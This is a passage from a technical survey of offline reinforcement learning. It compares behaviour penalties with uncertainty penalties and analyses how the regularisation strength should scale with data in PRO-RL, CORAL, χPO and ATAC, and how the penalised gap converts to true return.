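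That method penalises only actions missing from the log and does not change the values of logged actions. This works if the log gives accurate estimates for every action it contains. It would give no protection in the 52-action example, because each lucky action appears in the log once.

### Penalising uncertainty instead

A learner can instead lower each action's estimate by an amount that depends on how many records the action has. Suppose this amount is c/√n in the 52-action example, where n is now the number of records of that action. With c = 1, the best action scores 0.66, the 0.5 action 0.46 and each lucky action 0. The learner always takes the best action, so it has no shortfall. The same is true for any c above about 0.32.

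The two kinds of penalty differ most when an action is rare but well measured. In the earlier example, a good action had 10,000 records in a log of a million. Regularising with half chi-squared led to a loss of 0.89, whereas the uncertainty penalty with c = 1 is 0.01.

Buckman and colleagues give general bounds on the loss with and without pessimism. Without it, the bound includes the largest uncertainty of any policy, which is huge in most real problems. Subtracting the full uncertainty from each policy's estimated value removes this term. The learner then needs only one good policy whose value can be estimated well from the data.

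They also show that a behaviour penalty is a special case of an uncertainty penalty, equivalent to assuming the largest possible uncertainty about every departure from the log, whatever the data contain. They conclude that uncertainty penalties are strictly better in principle. In a gridworld with logs of up to 200,000 steps, the uncertainty-based method approached the optimal return as the data grew. The behaviour-penalised method improved on imitation but stayed short of the optimum because its penalty did not shrink.

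Pessimism about uncertainty can itself lead a learner to reject a good action that has few records. Deng, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *False Correlation Reduction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, divide a learner's loss into three parts. One comes from choosing actions that look good by chance, another from uncertainty about the optimal policy's actions, and the last from imperfect optimisation. Subtracting a valid bound U on the error at each step stops the chance effects from adding to the loss. With exact optimisation, the remaining loss is at most twice the discounted sum of U along the optimal policy's path. The guarantee is therefore weak if that path depends on an action with a single record.

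Obtaining U is harder. Counting records works in a table, but a neural network may never see the same state twice. In 2020, Buckman and colleagues thought that the only uncertainty estimate then available for neural networks was the trivial one, which results in a behaviour penalty. They tested such a penalty on simplified Atari games with 500,000 logged steps. The penalised learner matched imitation on near-optimal data and usually improved on it with more varied data. On the game Freeway, however, it barely improved on imitation, while a learner with no penalty came close to the optimum on some of the logs.

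Deng and colleagues estimate uncertainty from the disagreement among several value networks. They found that the networks alone did not estimate it well enough, because early in training the policy drifts towards actions that none of them has learned about. Their method therefore also starts with a behaviour penalty, which keeps the policy close to the logged behaviour while the networks learn. It then reduces the penalty towards zero, so the final policy depends mainly on the uncertainty estimates.

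## How strong should the penalty be for a given amount of data?

With more records, estimation errors shrink and the penalty can be weaker. Theorists ask how fast alpha should fall as the number of records N grows, if the learned policy's return is to approach that of the unregularised optimum. Two analyses of the PRO-RL algorithm reached quite different answers because the penalty served a different purpose in each.

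### PRO-RL and its density ratios

PRO-RL, short for primal-dual regularised offline reinforcement learning, is the algorithm behind the occupancy results of Zhan and colleagues. It starts from the fact that an occupancy d is possible only if the flow through every state balances:

Σ_a d(s, a) = (1 − γ) · μ_0(s) + γ · Σ P(s|s', a') · d(s', a')

Here μ_0(s) is the probability of starting in s, and the last sum is the flow arriving from other states. Average reward is linear in d, so finding the best occupancy is a linear program. PRO-RL subtracts alpha times an f-divergence between d and the data distribution d_D.

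A log contains no samples from the new policy, so PRO-RL works with the density ratio w(s, a) = d(s, a)/d_D(s, a). Averages under the policy then become weighted averages over the log. A multiplier v(s) for each state enforces the flow balance and acts as a value function. PRO-RL picks w to maximise, and v to minimise,

(1 − γ) · E_start[v(s)] + E_log[w(s, a) · (r + γv(s') − v(s))] − alpha · E_log[f(w(s, a))]

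It searches for both within sets of candidates fixed in advance, such as neural networks of a given size. In each state, the final policy is proportional to w · π_b.

The earlier example with states A, B and C shows why alpha = 0 can fail. In A, action L leads to B, which earns a reward of 1, and action R leads to C, which is missing from the log. Suppose the only candidate value function is the true one, which equals 1 in all three states because the right action in C would earn the reward too. One candidate ratio puts all the weight in A on L, and the other puts it on R.

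If we ignore discounting, r + v(s') − v(s) is zero for every logged pair, so the two candidates have the same score and more data cannot break the tie. If PRO-RL selects R, its guess in C earns the reward half the time. Zhan and colleagues show that alpha = 0 does work, with a loss of order N^(−1/2), if the log covers the states of every policy and the optimal policy visits every logged state often enough, but few logs meet that condition.

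### The N^(−1/6) rate

With a positive alpha, the regularisation cost is at most proportional to alpha. Zhan and colleagues bound the estimation error in three steps:

1. With high probability, the objective computed from the log differs from the true one by at most some u for all candidates at once, where u is of order N^(−1/2).
2. The learned ratio's true objective is therefore within 2u of the best.
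3. The penalty gives the objective a curvature of at least alpha · m in w, where m is the strong convexity modulus of f. A ratio within 2u of the best score must then lie within √(4u/(alpha · m)) of the best ratio, measured as a root mean square over the log.

The lost return is at most 2/(1 − γ) times that distance. Leaving out constants, the whole shortfall is at most

alpha + 1/(alpha^(1/2) · N^(1/4))

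The bound is smallest at alpha = 0.63 · N^(−1/6), where it equals 1.89 · N^(−1/6). With a million records, that gives an alpha of 0.063 and a bound of 0.19. The number of records needed to guarantee a shortfall of at most ε grows as ε^(−6), so halving the guaranteed shortfall takes 64 times as much data.

For a quadratic penalty, the required number of records also grows with the sixth power of 1/(1 − γ), which is a factor of 10^12 at γ = 0.99. It grows with the fourth power of the coverage coefficient of π* and the square of the coefficient of π*_alpha. The first term of the bound can also be far too high, because the regularisation cost is zero when alpha is below some positive threshold.

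### Two arms and a missing weight

In 2022, Rashidinejad and colleagues analysed the same algorithm in a single-state bandit and found that a much smaller alpha suffices. They began with a case in which alpha = 0 fails even though the log contains both arms. The first arm always pays 0.5. The second pays 1 a third of the time and 0 otherwise, and it appears in the log about twice, however large N is. The only candidate value is the correct one, 0.5. There are two candidate ratios: one puts all its weight on the first arm, and the other gives the first arm 0 and the second arm, say, 10.

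Without a penalty, PRO-RL chooses the second arm whenever that arm's few records contain more successes than failures. This happens in about 19% of large logs and loses 1/6 of return each time, so the risk does not fall as N grows.

This happens because the second candidate does not describe a policy. Its density ratios should average 1 over the log, but with N = 10,000 they average only 0.002. The objective assigns the missing 0.998 the value v = 0.5, which is what the best arm earns. One or two lucky records are then enough to make the second candidate score higher, and rescaling its total weight of 0.002 produces a policy that always chooses the second arm.

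Even a weak penalty prevents this. The half chi-squared penalty subtracts almost nothing from the good candidate's score but about alpha/2 from the bad candidate's, because the bad candidate's ratio for the common arm is 0 instead of 1. Five lucky records would raise the bad candidate's score by only 0.0025, so any alpha above 0.005 is enough. The penalty has no regularisation cost here up to an alpha of about 1/6.

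Rashidinejad and colleagues' general proof uses the same idea. The curvature argument implies that the learned ratios average at least 1 − √(4u/(alpha · m)), so setting alpha = 16u/m makes their average at least one half. They then bound the shortfall by a constant times (alpha + N^(−1/2)) divided by the average ratio. Since u is of order N^(−1/2), so are alpha and the shortfall. This proof only requires the average ratio to be large enough, not that the learned ratios be close to the regularised optimum, as Zhan and colleagues' analysis does.

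### Why several states are harder

In a contextual bandit, the ratios must average 1 in every state, and a penalty that is strong enough overall can be too weak in a rare state. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that PRO-RL does not achieve the N^(−1/2) rate in this setting. Their proof uses one kind of problem for large alpha and another for small alpha.

For large alpha, suppose a single state has two arms whose rewards differ by alpha, and the better arm makes up 1% of the log. With a half chi-squared penalty, the regularised optimum takes the better arm only 2% of the time, so it loses 0.98 · alpha. This loss shrinks more slowly than N^(−1/2) if alpha does.

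The second problem, for alpha of order N^(−1/2) or smaller, has a rare state with probability N^(−1/4). With 100 million records, this state makes up 1% of the log, or a million records. The best arm there gives a reward of 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, so its average reward in the log is typically off by 0.0005. An alpha of 0.0001 is too small to offset an error of that size. If the average happens to be low, a candidate that puts no weight on the rare state scores higher than the correct one, and PRO-RL then chooses between the two arms there at random. The loss is about 0.0008, or eight times N^(−1/2).

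The proposition is that for every alpha there is a problem, which may depend on alpha, on which PRO-RL converges more slowly than N^(−1/2). The proof does not establish the stronger version in the paper's introduction, in which PRO-RL is this slow on a single problem for every alpha. The weaker version still means that no rule that sets alpha from N alone achieves N^(−1/2) on every problem. It does not establish how much slower the best rule must be, or whether a learner that knew more about its problem could do better. It also applies to PRO-RL with limited sets of candidates, not to every method with a behaviour penalty.

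### The three-state example again

When a problem has several steps, a candidate ratio can average 1 over the log even though no policy can produce it. Rashidinejad and colleagues reuse the example with states A, B and C, with a log of 25% L, 50% R and 25% visits to B. The candidate for L has a ratio of 2 on L and 2 on B, and the candidate for R has a ratio of 1 on R and 2 on B. Both average 1, but the candidate for R is impossible because R never leads to B.

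A quadratic penalty makes the problem worse here. The mean squared ratio is 2 for the L candidate and 1.5 for the R candidate, because R is more common in the log. PRO-RL therefore chooses R at every positive alpha, even with unlimited data.

Rashidinejad and colleagues reconcile this with Zhan and colleagues' guarantee by noting that the guarantee requires the log to cover the regularised optimum as well as π*. They explain that the penalty spreads the regularised optimum over both L and R, so that policy visits C, and the guarantee applies only if the log contains data on C.

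This explanation has a problem, because the exact occupancy penalty is infinite for any policy that visits C. The regularised optimum therefore always chooses L, and the log covers that policy. The guarantee also requires the candidate value functions to include the regularised one, and this is the assumption that fails. With a penalty of alpha · w², the optimality conditions put the value of B at 1 − 4 · alpha and the value of C at no more than 1 − 8 · alpha. If the candidates include a function with these values, PRO-RL chooses L. The exact penalty steers the policy away from C, as Zhan and colleagues intended, but the learner benefits only if its value functions can represent this effect.

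Zhan and colleagues' cap on the density ratio also removes the double coverage requirement if the practitioner sets the cap at the coverage coefficient of π* or somewhat higher. The capped regularised optimum then always meets the coverage condition, but the candidates must still include its density ratio and value function.

### Enforcing the balance directly

If the regulariser's main job is to keep the learned occupancy valid, a learner can enforce validity without penalising departure from the log. Rashidinejad and colleagues do this with an augmented Lagrangian, a standard technique that adds a squared penalty for violating a constraint. For a bandit, they replace the behaviour penalty with

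(E_log[w(a)] − 1)²

For a contextual bandit, the squared violation is computed in each state and averaged over states. For a Markov decision process, the state occupancy implied by the ratios is compared with the resulting policy's actual state occupancy.

The term is zero for every valid occupancy, including that of π*, so it adds no regularisation cost and needs no tuning as N grows. In the two-arm bandit, it subtracts almost 1 from the bad candidate, far more than lucky records can add. In the three-state example, it subtracts at least 0.5 from the R candidate, because that policy spends half its time in C but its ratios imply it spends none there.

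This method is cautious because it caps the ratios. In a bandit, if no candidate ratio exceeds 10 and the learned ratios average at least one half, the final policy chooses each action at most 20 times as often as that action appears in the log. Rashidinejad and colleagues conclude that behaviour penalties in this family of algorithms matter more for keeping the occupancy valid than for keeping the policy near the log.

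The full algorithm, CORAL, achieves a loss of order N^(−1/2) over sequences of decisions when the log covers π*, but its assumptions are demanding. Estimating the squared term requires an auxiliary function, and the candidate functions must include the right one for every density ratio under consideration, not just the optimal ratio. One version also needs a set of models that contains the true dynamics, and the other needs a second set of auxiliary functions. The practitioner still has to choose the cap, and the paper contains no experiments. For bandits, the bound grows with the square of the coverage coefficient C, compared with √C for a method that subtracts explicit uncertainty estimates. At C = 25, these factors are 625 and 5.

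### Chi-squared preference optimisation

Other work keeps the behaviour penalty but changes its shape. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* studies language models trained on a fixed set of human comparisons, in which a person marks the better of two responses that a reference model wrote to the same prompt. The paper assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring response a to response b is exp(r(a))/(exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))), where r is the reward.

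The usual method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), penalises KL divergence from the reference model. It inverts the formula for the regularised optimum to express a response's reward as alpha · log(π/π_b), up to a constant, and fits the policy directly to the comparisons. The proposed alternative, chi-squared preference optimisation (χPO), replaces log(π/π_b) with π/π_b + log(π/π_b), which corresponds to a penalty of half the chi-squared divergence plus the KL divergence. The KL term keeps every probability above zero, which allows the formula to be inverted.

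The goal is a single-policy guarantee, meaning that the learner does nearly as well as any policy the log covers well, even if the log covers other policies badly. Let u be the typical error of the estimated rewards on the reference model's own responses, and let c be a policy's average probability ratio, which is one plus its chi-squared divergence. The average error on that policy's responses can be as large as about u · √c. A chi-squared penalty with coefficient alpha grows in proportion to c, so it exceeds the error when c is large enough. Leaving out constants, the error can exceed the penalty by at most u²/(4 · alpha), the maximum of u · √c − alpha · c, whichever policy the learner chooses.

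A KL penalty has no such limit because it never exceeds alpha · log c. If u is 0.01 and c is 10,000, the error can reach 1. Offsetting that error requires an alpha of 0.11 under KL but only 0.0002 under half chi-squared.

Leaving out constants again, the resulting bound on the loss against a comparison policy with average ratio c is

u · √c + alpha · c + u²/alpha

The best choice is alpha = u/√c, which gives a loss of order u · √c but requires knowing c. When c is unknown, setting alpha = u gives a loss of order u · c, which is five times as large when c is 25. Since u is of order N^(−1/2), both choices of alpha shrink at that rate. The guarantee also covers the reference model, for which c is 1, so the trained model cannot be much worse than the one it started from.

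The paper illustrates the difference with four possible responses to one prompt. A safe response has reward 0.5 and makes up half of the reference model's output. A worthless one makes up nearly all the rest. Two others are very rare, and one of them has reward 1 and the other 0. With 1,000 comparisons and a probability of 1 in 2,000 for each rare response, about 14% of logs contain neither. The learner then cannot tell which is the good one and may guess wrongly. It should still be able to do about as well as always giving the safe response. If it guesses wrongly, it loses this much by comparison:

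| alpha | Loss with KL | Loss with χPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.006 |
| 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.003 |
| 0.145 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| 0.3 | 0.08 | 0.15 |

With KL, the bad response becomes more likely than the safe one once alpha falls below 1/(2 · log N), or 0.072 here. A well-chosen KL penalty still does quite well in this example, with a loss of 0.03 at alpha = 0.145, although χPO's best loss is ten times smaller. The larger problem is that the KL threshold falls very slowly as data accumulate, and is still 0.036 with a million comparisons. A KL penalty of that strength can add considerable loss in other problems, such as the earlier example of 101 nearly tied treatments, where the regularisation cost was close to alpha. The paper also constructs a more elaborate example in which no KL strength works well.

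In a test on summarising posts with a one-billion-parameter model, χPO was also less sensitive to alpha than DPO. With one pass through the data, reducing alpha from 0.05 to 0.005 lowered the win rate against a fixed baseline from 55.8% to 14.7% for DPO and from 56.5% to 50.6% for χPO.

The guarantee depends on the Bradley–Terry model, and its constants grow exponentially with the range of rewards. The paper proves that no algorithm can have a comparable single-policy guarantee if preferences can be circular, so that people prefer a to b, b to c and c to a.

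### Improving on the log at many strengths

When alpha is hard to set, a method that is safe over a wide range of strengths is useful even if it is not always close to optimal. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, designed such a method, ATAC. For each policy, a critic chooses the value function f that minimises

alpha · E_log[f(s, π) − f(s, a)] + Bellman error

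where f(s, π) is the average value of the policy's actions, a is the logged action, and the Bellman error measures how badly f fits the logged rewards and transitions. The paper puts its parameter on the Bellman error, so alpha here is the inverse of that parameter. CQL's objective has the same two parts. The policy, in turn, maximises the critic's estimate of its advantage over the log, E_log[f(s, π) − f(s, a)].

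With unlimited data, the learned policy is never worse than the behaviour policy, whatever the value of alpha. For each policy, the critic picks the value function f that minimises its objective. One option is the policy's true value function, which has no Bellman error and gives the policy's true advantage over the behaviour policy, so the critic's estimate of that advantage is never too high. The behaviour policy's own estimate is zero for any f. The learned policy has the highest estimate, so its estimate is at least zero and its true advantage is at least as large.

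With N records, the possible shortfall against the behaviour policy is of order N^(−1/2) + 1/(alpha · N), plus any optimisation error. Any alpha of order N^(−1/2) or larger keeps the shortfall at order N^(−1/2). Competing with the best covered policy takes more careful tuning, with alpha of order N^(−2/3), and the loss then falls as N^(−1/3).

On one log for the simulated robot Hopper, ATAC improved on the behaviour policy at strengths from 0.1 to 100. A version that minimised the policy's estimated value, without comparing it with the log, improved on the behaviour policy only in a narrow range of strengths. The argument assumes that the candidate policies include the behaviour policy and that the candidate value functions include the true ones. No strength produced an improvement on eight logs for a robotic hand, which contained human demonstrations and imitations of them. Cheng and colleagues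 suspect that the first assumption failed on those logs.

### Choosing alpha from the log alone

The theoretical results give different orders for alpha, even with the same goal of approaching the best policy that the log covers:

| Method | Order of alpha | Order of the loss | Data needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRO-RL, sequences of decisions | N^(−1/6) | N^(−1/6) | 64 times as much |
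| PRO-RL, one state | N^(−1/2) | N^(−1/2) | 4 times as much |
| χPO | N^(−1/2) | N^(−1/2) | 4 times as much |
| ATAC | N^(−2/3) | N^(−1/3) | 8 times as much |

These orders do not give a usable number, because the constants are large. Rashidinejad and colleagues give an explicit formula for alpha in the one-state case. With a half chi-squared penalty, ratios up to 10, values up to 1, a million records, and a logarithm term of 13.8 (set by the number of candidates and the confidence level), alpha is about 3.7. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a penalty that strong would raise a good action's share from 10% in the log to at most 12%. Reaching an alpha of 0.01 under their formula would take about 140 billion records.

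The best alpha also depends on quantities that the practitioner cannot determine from the log. For χPO, one of these is the average ratio of the policy worth competing with. The χPO paper shows that a single alpha can achieve the better rate against all comparison policies at once, but notes that it is unclear how to find that alpha from data. For PRO-RL, the best alpha depends on the approximation error, which measures how far the candidates are from the right ratio and value function. This error adds a permanent part to Zhan and colleagues' bound, and the alpha that minimises that part is proportional to the cube root of the error. Leaving out constants, the best alpha is 0.1 for an error of 0.001 and 0.01 for an error of one in a million. Zhan and colleagues suggest using an upper limit on the error, but the practitioner has to supply it.

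Training policies at several strengths and keeping the one with the highest estimated return is unreliable when actions have few records. In the earlier example with 50 actions tried once each, this method would select alpha = 0, whose policy has an estimated return of 1.00 but a true return of 0.30. Holding back part of the log for testing does not solve the problem, because an action with a single record cannot appear in both the training and test data.

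The same log can be consistent with opposite answers. If the 15 actions that succeeded on their only trial really were that good, alpha = 0 would lose nothing and alpha = 0.25 would lose 0.34. If they were lucky, as in the original example, alpha = 0 would lose 0.40 and alpha = 0.25 would lose 0.085. Determining which case applies requires prior knowledge or new trials.

Cheng and colleagues call choosing such settings from offline data a difficult open question, and they selected ATAC's strength for each dataset by testing policies in the simulator. They argue that a wide safe range makes this kind of tuning more acceptable outside simulators. A clinic could start with a strong penalty and lower it gradually, testing each new policy on a limited number of patients. It could be reasonably confident that those patients would do no worse than under the existing rules.

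## What changes when success is measured against the regularised optimum?

In the worst case, guaranteeing a true return within ε of the optimum takes a number of records proportional to 1/ε², so halving the shortfall takes four times as much data. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 prove that about 1/ε records are enough, but they measure a different shortfall, the penalised gap:

penalised gap = [J(π*_alpha) − alpha · D(π*_alpha‖π_b)] − [J(π̂) − alpha · D(π̂‖π_b)]

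Measuring success against the regularised optimum leaves out the regularisation cost. In the clinic, the learner that estimated B's recovery rate at 0.40 fell 0.192 short of the best treatment, but its penalised gap was only 0.026.

### Why the penalised gap shrinks faster

Under a reverse KL penalty, the score formula for a single decision makes the penalised gap equal to alpha · KL(π̂‖π*_alpha). The table shows how it responds in the clinic at alpha = 0.1 when the learner underestimates B by different amounts:

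| Error in B's recovery rate | Share given B | Penalised gap | Return lost against π*_alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 8% | 0.0262 | 0.032 |
| 0.1 | 20% | 0.0095 | 0.020 |
| 0.05 | 29% | 0.0027 | 0.011 |
| 0.025 | 35% | 0.0007 | 0.006 |

By the last rows, halving the error divides the penalised gap by almost four but only halves the lost return. The penalised score curves to a peak at π*_alpha, where its slope is zero, so a small step away lowers it in proportion to the square of the step. True return is still rising there as B's share grows, so a small step changes it in direct proportion.

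If the reward estimates are off by u, the policy moves by about u/alpha. The curvature is proportional to alpha, so the penalised gap is of order alpha · (u/alpha)² = u²/alpha. With N records, u² is of order 1/N, so reaching a penalised gap of ε takes about 1/(alpha · ε) records. This argument holds only when u is small compared with alpha. For larger errors, the penalised gap grows in proportion to u, as the loss does without a penalty, and the learner needs 1/ε² records again.

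### Reverse KL still needs coverage

The error u also depends on how well the log covers the relevant actions. In 2025, Zhao and colleagues proved that about C/(alpha · ε) records are enough for contextual bandits under reverse KL, where C measures how well the log covers the regularised optimum alone. Earlier analyses either required coverage of every policy or needed 1/ε² records.

The obstacle was a step that bounds the penalised gap by 1/alpha times the average squared reward error under some policy between π̂ and π*_alpha. That intermediate policy may favour overestimated actions with few records. Zhao and colleagues remove this obstacle with a pessimistic algorithm, which fits the rewards by least squares, subtracts a bound on each estimate's error, and applies the usual reverse KL formula to the result. With high probability, any remaining errors are underestimates. Moving from π*_alpha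 towards π̂ shifts probability away from the most underestimated actions, so the average squared error is largest under π*_alpha, and the data need to cover only that policy.

They also prove that, for any algorithm, some problem requires at least on the order of C · min{1/(alpha · ε), 1/ε²} records. This nearly matches the upper bound, but the two bounds measure coverage differently. The lower bound uses the largest probability ratio, C, while the upper bound uses a measure of how far accuracy on the logged actions carries over to other actions, given the reward functions under consideration. In a table with |S| contexts and |A| actions, the latter is at most |S| · |A| · C, but it can be far smaller. For example, suppose a third treatment combines two common ones and its benefit is the sum of theirs. The log may hardly contain the combination, which makes C huge, but its reward can be estimated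 from data on the two common treatments.

### Strongly convex penalties need no coverage term

When f is strongly convex with modulus m, the method in the same paper needs only about 1/(m · alpha · ε) records. This bound has no coverage term, and the method doesn't use pessimism. A lower bound matches the upper bound when ε is small.

The proof bounds how strongly the policy reacts to errors in the estimated reward. When the estimate for an action changes by a small amount, the action's probability changes by at most π_b(a)/(m · alpha) times that amount. The penalised gap is therefore at most 1/(m · alpha) times the squared reward error averaged over the log, which least squares keeps small. An action with a share p of the log has about pN records, so its squared error is of order 1/(pN). The average weights this error by p, so the action contributes about 1/N however rare it is.

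Suppose two actions are equally good, but the learner overestimates one of them by 0.3, and that action makes up only 1% of the log. At alpha = 0.1, the learned policy chooses it 4% of the time under half chi-squared, with a penalised gap of 0.004, and 17% of the time under reverse KL, with a gap of 0.033. Neither policy loses any true return, because the actions are equally good.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the missing coverage term to the strength of the penalty, which keeps both the learned policy and the regularised optimum close to the log. The learner no longer needs good coverage of a distant policy because it is no longer measured against one. If a distant policy would have performed better, the shortfall now counts as part of the regularisation cost.

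### The simulations

Zhao and colleagues checked these rates on two-armed bandits taken from their lower-bound proofs, averaging 100 trials at each sample size. They fitted a line to the log of the penalised gap against log N and report slopes in line with the predicted −1 for both penalties. The results depended on the logged data's coverage for reverse KL but not for chi-squared. When they lowered m in proportion to 1/N, which should keep the gap constant, the measured gap stayed roughly constant.

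A larger simulation, with 100 arms described by 20 features, compared a uniform behaviour policy with two that mostly chose among the worst arms. The penalised gap differed consistently between the three policies' logs under reverse KL, but was nearly the same for all three under chi-squared once the sample was large enough.

Their last test used MNIST, a set of 60,000 images of handwritten digits, with each image as a context and the ten digits as actions. One behaviour policy was uniform, and the other chose 0 half the time and a random digit otherwise. Under chi-squared, the difference between the two logs disappeared at moderate sample sizes. Under reverse KL, it was considerable in small samples but also faded as the data grew, so this test supports a lasting coverage effect less clearly than the simulations do. All the experiments measure the penalised gap, so they don't show how much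 reward the learned policies earned.

### From bandits to sequences of decisions

The 2026 papers extend the fast rate to other penalties and to longer tasks. The table omits constants and logarithms, and the bandit results from 2025 also omit a factor for the size of the set of reward functions. C always refers to the regularised optimum, and H is the horizon.

| Source | Problem | Data | Records for a penalised gap of ε |
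|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues (2025) | Contextual bandit, reverse KL | Offline | C/(alpha · ε) |
| Zhao and colleagues (2025) | Contextual bandit, strongly convex f | Offline | 1/(m · alpha · ε) |
| Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* | Tabular bandit, reverse KL | Offline | \|S\| · \|A\| · C/(ε · max{ε, alpha}) |
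| Zhao and colleagues (2026) | Tabular bandit, forward KL | Offline | C² · \|S\| · \|A\|/(alpha · ε) |
| Hao and colleagues | Q-learning over H steps, reverse KL | Offline | H⁷ · \|S\| · \|A\| · C/(alpha · ε) |
| Liu | Discounted decision process, reverse KL | Simulator | H³ · (number of state-action pairs)/(ε · max{ε, alpha}) |

Ji and colleagues identify where the fast rate stops applying. Let B = |S| · |A| · C/N. The penalised gap is of order B/alpha when alpha is above √B, and of order √B when alpha is below it. They prove matching lower bounds in both ranges, up to logarithmic factors. With one context, ten actions, C = 10 and 10,000 records, B is 0.01, so the rate changes at alpha = 0.1. The penalised gap is of order 0.01 at alpha = 1. At alpha = 0.01 it is of order 0.1, whereas B/alpha would give 1.

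The number of actions matters whether the penalty is strong or weak. A strong penalty keeps the policy spread over many actions, so the learner needs good reward estimates for all of them. Under a weak penalty, the number matters when many actions tie for best, because the regularised optimum spreads over all of them. C is then small even though the log has few records of each tied action, and the hardest problems have both of these features.

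For forward KL, Zhao and colleagues' 2026 paper also proves a lower bound of |S| · |A|/(alpha · ε) for logs with even coverage. It is still unknown whether the factor C² is necessary. The learner again needs pessimism, but this requires a different proof because the average squared error is no longer guaranteed to be largest under π*_alpha.

Pessimism greatly improves the guarantee in longer tasks. Hao and colleagues prove a 1/ε rate for ordinary Q-learning with a KL penalty and no pessimism, but their bound contains the factor exp(H(H + 1)/alpha), which is about 10¹³ at H = 5 and alpha = 1. Raising alpha to the order of H² would control this factor, but they note that copying the reference policy may then be accurate enough without any data. Adding pessimism by subtracting an uncertainty bonus removes the exponential factor and leaves a factor of H⁷.

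Liu's H³ is much better, but it assumes a simulator that the learner can query for any state and action, any number of times. This removes the coverage problem. It also lets the learner sample more where errors matter most, which on three small test problems lowered the penalised gap by a factor of up to about 2.6 compared with sampling every pair equally. An offline learner can't choose how samples are allocated, because the behaviour policy determines that. Liu's simulations with H = 40 also show both rates, with the penalised gap falling as N^(−1/2) up to roughly H³/alpha² samples per pair and as 1/N after that. The switch comes at about 64,000 samples per pair for alpha = 1 and 6.4 million for alpha = 0.1.

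### Converting to true return

A small penalised gap does imply something about true return. For any policy π̂ whose penalised gap is at most ε, comparing its score with that of π* gives

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ ε + alpha · D(π*‖π_b)

Choosing an alpha that makes the last term at most ε is enough to get within about 2ε of the unregularised optimum. Except for Liu's own conversion, the rates below are derived from the published theorems and are not stated in the papers. They assume that the log covers π*.

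With half chi-squared regularisation, if the best action makes up at least a share p = 1/C of the log in every context, the divergence of π* is at most (C − 1)/2. Alpha should therefore be about 2ε/C. Substituting this into 1/(alpha · ε) gives about C/ε² records, which again includes the coverage term C and the slow 1/ε² rate. A more sharply curved f does not help, because the divergence grows at least in proportion to m and alpha has to shrink by the same factor.

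In the earlier example, a good action with an advantage of 1 made up 1% of the log, and the regularised optimum under a half chi-squared penalty with alpha = 0.1 lost 0.89 of return. Ignoring constants, 1,000 records bring the learner within 0.01 of that poor policy's penalised score. Keeping the penalty's contribution below 0.01, whatever the size of the advantage, requires an alpha of about 0.0002, for which the same formula gives 500,000 records.

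Under reverse KL, the divergence of π* is at most log C, so alpha should be about ε/log C. The fast formula then gives C · log C/ε² records. This alpha is below ε whenever C is above e, so the problem falls in Ji and colleagues' slow range, where the log C factor disappears but 1/ε² remains. Under forward KL, the divergence of π* is infinite, but the closed form of the regularised optimum limits the extra loss to alpha · (1 + log(1 + 1/alpha)). An alpha of about ε/log(1/ε) is therefore small enough, and the number of records again grows as about 1/ε², ignoring logarithms and coverage factors.

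Zhao and colleagues state their 2025 theorems for "sufficiently small" ε, and a conversion in which alpha shrinks along with ε could violate that condition. However, their proofs establish the upper bounds at every sample size, so the conversions remain valid. The fast lower bounds are more restricted. The one for strongly convex penalties uses reward differences no larger than m · alpha, so it applies only when ε is at most about that size. It does not apply at the alphas chosen here, so it cannot show that C/ε² records are necessary, but older lower bounds for unregularised learning do.

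Liu makes the conversion explicitly for sequences of decisions with a simulator. Setting alpha to about ε/(H · log|A|) keeps the return lost to regularisation below ε, but the number of samples goes back to H³/ε² per state-action pair, the known optimum for unregularised learning. The offline result is worse than the unregularised one. With alpha = ε/(H · log C), Hao and colleagues' bound becomes about H⁸ · |S| · |A| · C · log C/ε², while an unregularised offline Q-learning method they cite needs about H⁴ · |S| · C/ε². They caution against comparing the original bounds directly because the two methods have different targets, but after conversion both bounds concern true return, and the penalised method has the weaker guarantee.

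### With an action gap

These conversions use the linear bound, which is far too high for reverse KL when one action is clearly best. Suppose the best action beats the next best by at least Delta in every context and makes up at least a share p of the log. Take the inequality that limited the reward adversary, with π*_alpha in place of π_b and 2 · alpha in place of alpha. For any learned policy it gives

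J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ 2 · (penalised gap) + 2 · alpha · ((1 − p)/p) · exp(−Delta/(2 · alpha))

The last term is below 2 · alpha · ε when alpha = Delta/(2 · log(1/(p · ε))). Because this alpha shrinks only logarithmically as ε falls, the number of records needed is about C · log(C/ε)/(Delta · ε), close to the fast rate. Once ε is small enough, alpha also exceeds ε, as Ji and colleagues require. With p = 0.1 and Delta = 0.1, this condition fails at ε = 0.01, where alpha would be 0.007. At ε = 0.001, alpha is 0.0054 and C/(alpha · ε) is about 1.8 million, compared with 10 million for C/ε².

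Half chi-squared does slightly better in this derivation because the return lost to regularisation reaches exactly zero at alpha = p · Delta. At half that strength, a policy's lost return is at most twice its penalised gap. About C/(Delta · ε) records are then enough, without the logarithm.

The gap produces this improvement even without a penalty. Wang, Cui and Du (2022), in *On Gap-dependent Bounds for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, analyse tabular value iteration with pessimistic estimates and measure success by true return. They prove that about H⁴ · |S| · C/(ε · Delta) logged trajectories suffice, where Delta is now the smallest positive gap at any step, and that some problems require at least H² · |S| · C/(ε · Delta). For a single decision, both bounds depend on C, Delta and ε in the same way as the bound from the chi-squared derivation. Their algorithm can be run without knowing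 the gap, whereas both penalised versions require Delta and p to set alpha.

Wang and colleagues also explain why a gap does not remove the dependence on ε altogether. If a state comes up with probability about ε, the log may contain too little data on it, and a wrong choice there lowers the expected return by about ε. They prove that about H³/(P · Delta²) trajectories are enough to identify an exactly optimal policy when every state-action pair that an optimal policy uses has probability at least P in the log. For one decision with P = 0.01 and Delta = 0.1, that is of the order of 10,000 records, whatever ε is. A penalised learner with a fixed alpha may never reach an exactly optimal policy, even though its penalised gap goes to zero at the fast rate.

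### When the penalised objective is the goal

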